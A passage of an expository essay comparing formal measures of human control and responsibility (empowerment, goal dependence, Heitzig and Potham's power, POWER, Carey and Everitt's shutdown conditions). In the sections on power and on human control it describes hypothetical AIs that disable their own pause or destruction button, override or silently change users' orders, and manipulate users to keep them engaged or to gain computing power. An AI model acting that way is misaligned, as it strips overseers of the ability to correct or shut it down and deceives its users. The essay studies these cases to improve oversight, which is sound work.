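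When all four dishes failed, 83 students gave one of the starter chefs an average blame rating of about 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The rating fell to 4.5 if the other starter succeeded, but was 5.4 if the main course succeeded instead. Three chefs failed in both of these cases, so equal sharing would predict equal blame. Chockler and Halpern's score correctly predicts less blame when the other starter succeeded (1/4) than when the main course did (1/2). But it also predicts that a successful main course increases the starter chef's blame from 1/3 to 1/2, and the students' ratings didn't increase.

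The students also blamed the main-course and dessert chefs more than the starter chefs when everyone failed, although all four have a degree of 1/3. Zultan and colleagues suggest that people count the ways in which someone could have become decisive. Dessert would have decided the result if the main course and either starter had succeeded, which gives two ways. A starter would have decided it only if both the main course and dessert had succeeded. They replace k with:

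N = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

Here each n is the number of changes needed along one path. For the dessert chef, N is 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1, so the degree rises from 1/3 to 1/2. In a later experiment with a different team, the four players' degrees under the revised score were 0.6, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.33. Participants' average blame ratings for these players, out of 20, were 19.3, 15.4, 13.0 and 13.4.

People sometimes give more blame to the player who was further from being decisive. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, compared two teams of four in which every player failed. The first team needed only one success, so any player could have saved it, and each had a degree of responsibility of 1. The second needed all four to succeed, so each player's degree was 1/4. The 40 participants gave more blame to a player in the second team.

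Lagnado and colleagues explain this by how critical a player seems before anyone acts. Participants rated players as highly critical if the team couldn't win without them. Probability difference doesn't capture this. If each teammate succeeds half the time, a player's success raises the first team's chance of winning from 7/8 to 1, and the second team's from 0 to 1/8. The difference is 1/8 in both teams, and empowerment is also equal, even though only the second team can't win without the player.

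Chockler and Halpern's score had a correlation of 0.77 with the responsibility ratings, and but-for dependence had 0.74. Combining each with a measure of how critical the player was raised these figures to 0.90 and 0.89. So the choice between the two counterfactual measures mattered less than what people thought of the player's role. Chockler and Halpern's graded score still did better on some comparisons. When the rules of the game stayed the same, blame rose from 48 to 58 to 82 as k fell from 2 to 1 to 0, but but-for dependence is 0 at both k = 2 and k = 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, writes that the score captures people's judgments "at a qualitative level", which seems about right.

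Backups also affect judgments of responsibility. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked people about a village where each ship needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. If the village has four carpenters but only two tailors, the carpenter who helped is easier to replace than the tailor who did. Across three experiments, people gave less responsibility to contributors who were easier to replace. This suggests they would give the shopkeeper less credit for a locked door when a security AI is ready to lock it, even though her degree of responsibility is 1 in the fuller model. This is a guess, because the experiments didn't include a backup that was certain to step in.

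### Feeling in control

Two people with the same options can feel very different amounts of control. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* explains that perceived control can differ from actual control, depending on how people assign responsibility for their successes and failures. Psychologists measure part of this with questionnaires about "locus of control". People with an internal locus believe that what happens to them depends mainly on their own actions, while people with an external locus attribute more of it to luck or other people.

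In the room experiment, people with a more internal locus of control tended to favour possible reach. They may assume they can make use of a slim chance. The survey component behind this result correlated with the fitted values of ℓ at 0.45, but it explained only 11% of the variation in survey answers. Modirshanechi and colleagues say the relationship needs more data.

*Sense of control buffers against stress* reports two studies, with 473 and 295 adults, in which people had to time their actions carefully to win rewards or avoid losses. The researchers varied how much control people felt by changing the task's difficulty, although every version was technically controllable.

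Empowerment matches this feeling better if an action is defined as an attempt to press at a particular instant, rather than as the press itself. Harder versions make the result of an attempt less reliable, which lowers the player's empowerment. If the action is the press itself, the player has the same options in every version.

### Working with a machine

People can hold someone more responsible when that person's teammate is an AI rather than a human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 participants in total. They described a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications, without saying which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned 7 to 14 more points of responsibility to a person with an AI teammate than to one with a human teammate, even when they imagined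 being that person themselves.

Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose what it did. Participants therefore assigned less responsibility to the team member who seemed to have fewer real options, which is closer to the reasoning behind empowerment than to a but-for test. But the stories left out how much the AI had influenced the decision, and no participant worked with an AI. The results concern blame in imagined cases, so they can't show how much control people feel when they use generative AI.

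Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, did have people work with machines, though with simple ones. In two experiments, participants classified items with the help of automated systems of varying quality. Douer and Meyer calculated each person's share of responsibility from how far the machine's output, M, failed to account for the person's action, A:

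Share = H(A | M)/H(A)

The share is 1 if the person's answers are independent of the machine's and 0 if the machine's answers completely determine them. Participants' ratings of their own responsibility correlated strongly with the shares calculated from their behaviour. Their options stayed the same, because they could always give either answer, but their influence varied and their ratings varied with it.

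This formula gives an odd result for the driver who follows a navigation assistant 95% of the time. If the assistant always recommends route 1, M never changes and can't account for any variation in the driver's route, so the driver's share is 1. If the assistant makes all eight recommendations equally often, the share is 0.38/3, or about 0.13, even though the driver defers just as much.

Douer and Meyer never varied the number of options, so their experiments can't show how much options matter to people. No published experiment seems to have varied options and realised influence separately in one task and then asked people how much control they had. A researcher could do this by giving one group eight routes and an assistant whose advice they nearly always follow, and another group two routes and no advice. If the first group behaved like our driver, they would have 3 bits of empowerment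 but only about 0.13 bits of goal dependence. The second group would have 1 bit of each if they were equally likely to want either route and always took the one they wanted. The first group should report more control if people judge it by their options, and the second group should report more if people judge it by whether their wishes affect the outcome.

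## Can one measure handle all these cases?

A driver who nearly always follows an assistant has more empowerment but less goal dependence than someone with two routes and no assistant. To rank their situations, we need a single number. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed one for AI systems that are meant to empower people. It combines a person's goal attainment across all the goals they might have:

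Power = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they pursued it, given the AI's policy and a model of how the person behaves, including habits and mistakes. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

Because the exponent ζ is greater than 1, unreliable goals count for less. With ζ = 2, a goal that the person reaches half the time counts as a quarter of a goal. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses with four different results between them gives 0 bits, because each result counts as a quarter of a goal and the total is one goal.

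*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which revises the measure, derives this formula from axioms. One axiom requires that multiplying every attainment probability by the same factor never changes which of two situations ranks higher, so the formula has to raise each probability to a power. Another requires the score to rise when attainment shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so the exponent ζ has to exceed 1. The logarithm makes power over two unrelated situations add up. The axioms don't determine ζ exactly, but the paper favours 2 for its symmetry. With ζ = 2, someone who can bring about any of k outcomes scores log₂ k, and someone whose outcome is decided by an even k-way lottery scores −log₂ k.

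The preference for reliability is the most debatable axiom. For a person who always picks the best action, the sum has the same form as the adjustable measure in the room experiment. Most of the people whom that measure fitted best had an exponent below 1. Heitzig and Potham, however, made their choice to give an AI an incentive to reduce uncertainty.

### How power relates to empowerment

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves a link between the two measures for a single step. A person's power is at least as large as their empowerment if every outcome is a goal, ζ is 1, and the person always takes the action most likely to reach their goal.

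To prove this, we take the highest probability that any action gives each outcome, and call the sum of these probabilities Z. Dividing each probability by Z gives a distribution q. No action makes an outcome more than Z times as likely as q does, so the divergence of any action's outcome distribution from q is at most log₂ Z. The mutual information between actions and outcomes can't exceed the average of these divergences, so empowerment is at most log₂ Z, which is the person's power.

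For larger values of ζ, the result becomes:

Power ≥ max over p(a) of [I(A;Y) − (ζ − 1) · H(Y | A)]

When ζ = 2, the right-hand side equals the information that actions carry about the outcome, minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. For the traveller whose two buses each stop at one of four villages at random, both sides equal −1 bit.

Power also reverses empowerment's ranking of the two railway levers. The lever that works 90% of the time gives 0.70 bits of power with ζ = 2. The lever that works 60% of the time and otherwise stops the train gives −0.18 bits, even if we count a stopped train as a possible goal. A worker who needs one particular train on the left branch would also prefer the lever that works 90% of the time.

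The proof fails for people who don't always take the best action, and their power can be far below their empowerment.

### Testing the measure on earlier cases

The driver who follows a fixed recommendation 95% of the time is one of those people. If they want route 1, they always get it. If they want any of the other seven routes, they get it 5% of the time. With ζ = 2, their power is:

log₂(1² + 7 × 0.05²) = log₂ 1.0175 ≈ 0.025 bits

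Without the assistant, power would be 3 bits, so the measure captures the loss of control that empowerment misses. If the assistant instead recommended whatever the driver wanted, all eight attainment probabilities would be 1 and power would also be 3 bits. The measure therefore includes Sen's indirect control, which Harms's measure leaves out.

The result is less welcome if the assistant names a random route each morning. The driver would then reach any wanted route with probability 0.169, which is also the average with the fixed recommendation. But power would fall to −2.13 bits, because squaring the probabilities gives more weight to one certain goal than to eight unlikely ones. It is hard to see why a driver should have over two bits more power when the assistant imposes the same route every day.

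The shopkeeper with the backup AI can always get the door locked but can never get it open, so her power is log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits. The player guessing the hidden coin gets whichever result they aim for half the time, so their power is log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. Their power would be the same if the host ignored the guess, so it can't show whether a guess mattered in a particular round.

The 2026 version requires every state, including the starting one, to meet at least one goal, so power can't fall below 0. If "not having guessed yet" counted as a goal, the player would have 0.58 bits of power. The paper drops this requirement when it compares power with empowerment, and so do the calculations here.

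The breaker operator has 1 bit of power, while the designer with the paint chart has 10. If goals are added up without weights, a blackout counts as much as a shade of blue. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests that an AI could weight goals by how likely people are to have them, but an unlikely goal can still matter a lot.

The stakes do enter when the paper combines many people's power into one objective for an AI:

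Aggregate power = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · Power_h)

Here h stands for a person, and a larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. A blackout would reduce what a million households can do, so an AI with this objective would have a reason to prevent one. The operator's score would still be 1 bit. The paper leaves for future work the influence that one person has over other people's power.

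This way of combining people's power also helps with bystanders. Suppose a user and a bystander have 2 bits each, and an assistant could raise the user to 5 bits by reducing the bystander to 0. The plain sum would rise from 4 bits to 5, but aggregate power with ξ = 1 would fall from 1 bit to −0.04, so the assistant would leave the bystander alone.

### Who decides which goals count?

On the toggle board, where a robot can either unlock four doors or let seven useless switches move, the result depends on the list of goals:

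| Goals on the list | Power with doors locked (bits) | Power with doors unlocked (bits) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in each of the four rooms | −∞ | 2 | Unlocks the doors |
| Being in each room or in the hall | 0 | 2.32 | Unlocks the doors |
| Every possible combination of location and switches after three steps | 6 | 2.32 | Locks the doors |

The −∞ is the logarithm of 0, since a person behind locked doors can't reach any of the four rooms.

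*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that listing goals can distort the result, for example if the list splits some goals into many more variations than others. It considers treating every possible state as a goal, so nobody has to write a list. On the toggle board, that would bring back the problem with empowerment, because the 64 switch patterns outnumber the four rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI could also game the choice of goals.

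Treating every location as a goal worked well in a small experiment. Heitzig and Potham put a simulated person behind a locked door in a grid world and trained a robot to increase the person's power, with every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without being told which square the person wanted to reach. The experiment had only one person and one layout, with no switches to divert the robot.

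### A model of the person

The deferring driver's score is low only because we put their 95% reliance into the model. At 50% reliance, their power would be 1.46 bits. If we assumed that they always acted on their own wishes, their power would be 3 bits, the same as their empowerment.

An AI that accounts for people's mistakes can be more considerate. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to choose the option they want as any particular other option. With k options, they choose the one they want with probability 20/(20 + k − 1). For ζ = 2, their power is highest with 19 options, at 2.40 bits, although they get what they want only 53% of the time. With all 1,024 colours on the paint chart, they would get the intended colour 2% of the time and have −1.41 bits of power, but empowerment would still favour the full chart.

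The same reasoning explains why a robot might ask for confirmation. In an example from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching a goal by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, discounted attainment is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96, but asking for a second lowers it slightly because the added delay outweighs the reduction in mistakes.

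An inaccurate model can also be useful for training an AI. In the 2025 version, people expect the AI to do the worst thing that it hasn't committed to avoiding. Heitzig and Potham say they included this assumption because it gives the AI a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons, not because it's realistic. But an auditor who wants to know how much control a person has needs a model of what that person would actually do.

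### Average attainable value

The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues defined another measure, POWER, which doesn't require modeling mistakes or listing goals. Oberman describes it as the value an agent could expect if it acted optimally, averaged over a distribution of possible reward functions, each of which assigns a value to every outcome.

If the value of each route is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, the best of n routes is worth n/(n + 1) on average. A driver with eight routes then has a POWER of 0.89, and a driver with one route has 0.5. The deferring driver also has 0.89, because POWER is calculated as if people make the best use of their options.

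Oberman objects that POWER counts luck as control, since an agent that receives a high reward whatever it does has high POWER. If every road in a scenic valley were worth between 0.9 and 1, a driver there with only one road would have a POWER of 0.95, more than the driver with eight ordinary routes. We could remove the luck by subtracting what each driver would get by acting on someone else's values, which would leave the valley driver with 0 and the other with 0.39. But Harms's formula makes the same subtraction, and it gives servants credit for burning the dinner.

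POWER can reflect stakes if the range of possible values reflects them. Suppose each of the breaker's two positions could be worth anything up to $20 million, and each paint colour anything up to $500. On average, being able to choose would then be worth about $3.3 million to the operator and $250 to the designer. But someone has to supply those ranges, and the ranges determine the result. Oberman avoids using a distribution of rewards for this reason.

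### Does the AI follow a decision that the person really made?

Control over an AI can also be defined as a condition that is either met or not. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) say that a user controls an AI if it doesn't inappropriately influence the user's decision and if it fully follows that decision. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the user doesn't want to leave, or open a new window after the user asks it to stop.

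Their formal version covers a single decision, whether to shut the AI down, and has three requirements:

- **Obedience:** the AI would shut down with probability 1 if the user asked.
- **Vigilance:** the user asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the AI continue would be worse for them on average.
- **Caution:** shutting the AI down would leave the user no worse off on average than a neutral level.

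Caution stops an AI from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to turn it off. If the AI meets all three requirements, the user can't end up below the neutral level on average, because a vigilant user asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, and an obedient AI complies.

Obedience depends on what would happen if the user gave an instruction, even if they never do. The office worker always orders from restaurant A, but the AI would silently change any order for restaurant D. If we extend the definition to lunch orders, this AI fails it. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version that covers only instructions the user actually gives, and this AI would pass it.

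Obedience and vigilance together are provably equivalent to a change-of-mind test. To pass, the AI must still serve the user at least as well as shutting down would if the user had different values and gave different instructions, as long as the user remained vigilant. The test resembles goal dependence, but it scores the result by what the user wants, so a scrambled interface can fail.

An AI can do what its user wants now and still fail them if their goals change. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what they said. The user gets the right result for now, but if they came to care only about the chatbot obeying them, it would not do what they wanted.

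An AI that maximised aggregate human power might also fail. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, such an AI would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because its users would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. In one set of calculations, a user has 100 bits of power with the AI and 90 without it. The AI then leaves its pause button working only if it expects the user to press it on fewer than about one in eleven opportunities.

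Carey and Everitt's definition is hard to apply because vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the user. As they point out, designers who knew that could have the AI pursue it directly. The definition also allows some manipulation. For example, an AI curing cancer could manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as letting it continue was still better than shutting it down.

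In the driver's case, it is hard to decide which influence is inappropriate. The navigation assistant only gives advice, so it never disobeys. Telling the driver about a traffic jam seems fine, while flattering them until they stop checking the map doesn't, but many real messages fall in between. The test also doesn't measure how much the person can do, so an AI passes equally well whether the driver it obeys has two routes or eight.

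### Reporting two numbers

We could report a measure of options and a measure of dependence separately instead of combining them into one score. Oberman similarly measures the person's power and the advisor's separately. He argues that a single measure for both could credit the advisor with the person's own resourcefulness, or miss a message that changes nothing now but removes options later.

The deferring driver has 3 bits of empowerment but only 0.13 bits of goal dependence. An auditor who saw this gap would have reason to look for something weakening the link between the driver's wishes and their actions. The gap alone wouldn't identify the cause, since the commuter's habit of pressing button 1 produces a similar one.

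These two numbers are the same for a scrambled interface as for a working one, so the report must also include goal attainment. A robot choosing between two arrangements also needs a rule for weighing the numbers against each other, which brings back the problem of finding a single score.

### An estimate from usage logs

Companies that run AI systems can't easily observe what their users would have done with different goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a lower limit on goal dependence that requires only two averages from usage logs. One is p, the share of sessions in which users get what they were trying to get. The other is q, the share in which they would get it by chance, which equals the average number of goals that a session meets, divided by the number of possible goals. Then:

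Goal dependence ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The right-hand side is the divergence between two yes-or-no results: whether a session meets the user's actual goal and whether it meets a goal picked at random. It is 0 if users do no better or worse than chance. Unlike the earlier floor from goal attainment, it allows a single session to meet several goals.

Consider a scheduling assistant whose users have ten possible goals, such as meeting this week or meeting before noon. The average session meets two of them, so q is 0.2. If users get what they wanted in 800 of 1,000 sessions, p is 0.8 and the limit is:

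0.8 × log₂ 4 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.25 = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits

For ten equally likely goals, the measure could be at most 3.32 bits. If users succeeded in only 500 of 1,000 sessions a year later, the limit would fall to 0.32 bits, which would be a reason to investigate.

The limit would also be 0.32 bits if users never got what they wanted, because consistent failure gives information about their goals too. An auditor therefore has to check that p is above q. The limit can also be far below the true value, because it uses only whether each session met the goal. For the deferring driver, p is 0.169 and q is 0.125, so the limit is about 0.012 bits, while the true goal dependence is 0.13 bits.

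The logs must record what each user wanted, and the result depends on the list of goals and on how the company divides the log into sessions. The formula also assumes that all goals are equally likely, which isn't true of the worker who always wants lunch from A. If an auditor applied it to that worker, p would be 1 and q would be 1/4, giving 2 bits even if the AI changed all other orders to A. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the estimate only for monitoring, because training a system to raise it would make it unreliable.

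### The verdicts compared

In the table below, goal dependence assumes all goals are equally likely, and power uses ζ = 2. POWER assumes each outcome has an independent value between 0 and 1, so a person with no influence scores 0.5. Where a cell for the locked hall has two figures, the first counts only which room the person reaches, and the second counts every combination of location and switches after three steps. The last column extends Carey and Everitt's conditions beyond shutdown.

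Unlike worst-case empowerment, all the measures favour the commuter whose AI obeys her but could override her, because they use the AI's actual policy.

| Case | Empowerment (bits) | But-for dependence on the action | Goal dependence (bits) | Power (bits) | POWER | Carey and Everitt's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who follows a fixed recommendation 95% of the time | 3 | Yes | 0.13 | 0.025 | 0.89 | Depends on whether the influence is inappropriate |
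| Hall with locked doors and useless switches | 9 | Yes, through the switches | 0 | −∞ or 6 | 0.5 or 0.98 | Fails: the robot blocks the person's choice |
| Scrambled two-goal interface | 0.9 | Yes, when it works | 0.9 | −∞ | 0.65 | Fails: it delivers the wrong result |
| Shopkeeper with a backup AI | 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Fails: the AI would lock the door anyway |
| Lunch orders with D blocked | 1.58 | Yes, for an order from A | 1.5 | 1.58 | 0.75 | Fails, but passes the weaker version if nobody orders D |
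| Obedient AI that could override the commuter | 2 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | Passes, if it doesn't manipulate her |
| Guessing a hidden coin | 0 | Yes | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | Doesn't apply |
| Breaker for a million homes | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | Doesn't apply |
| Paint chart with 1,024 colours | 10 | Yes | 10 | 10 | 0.999 | Doesn't apply |
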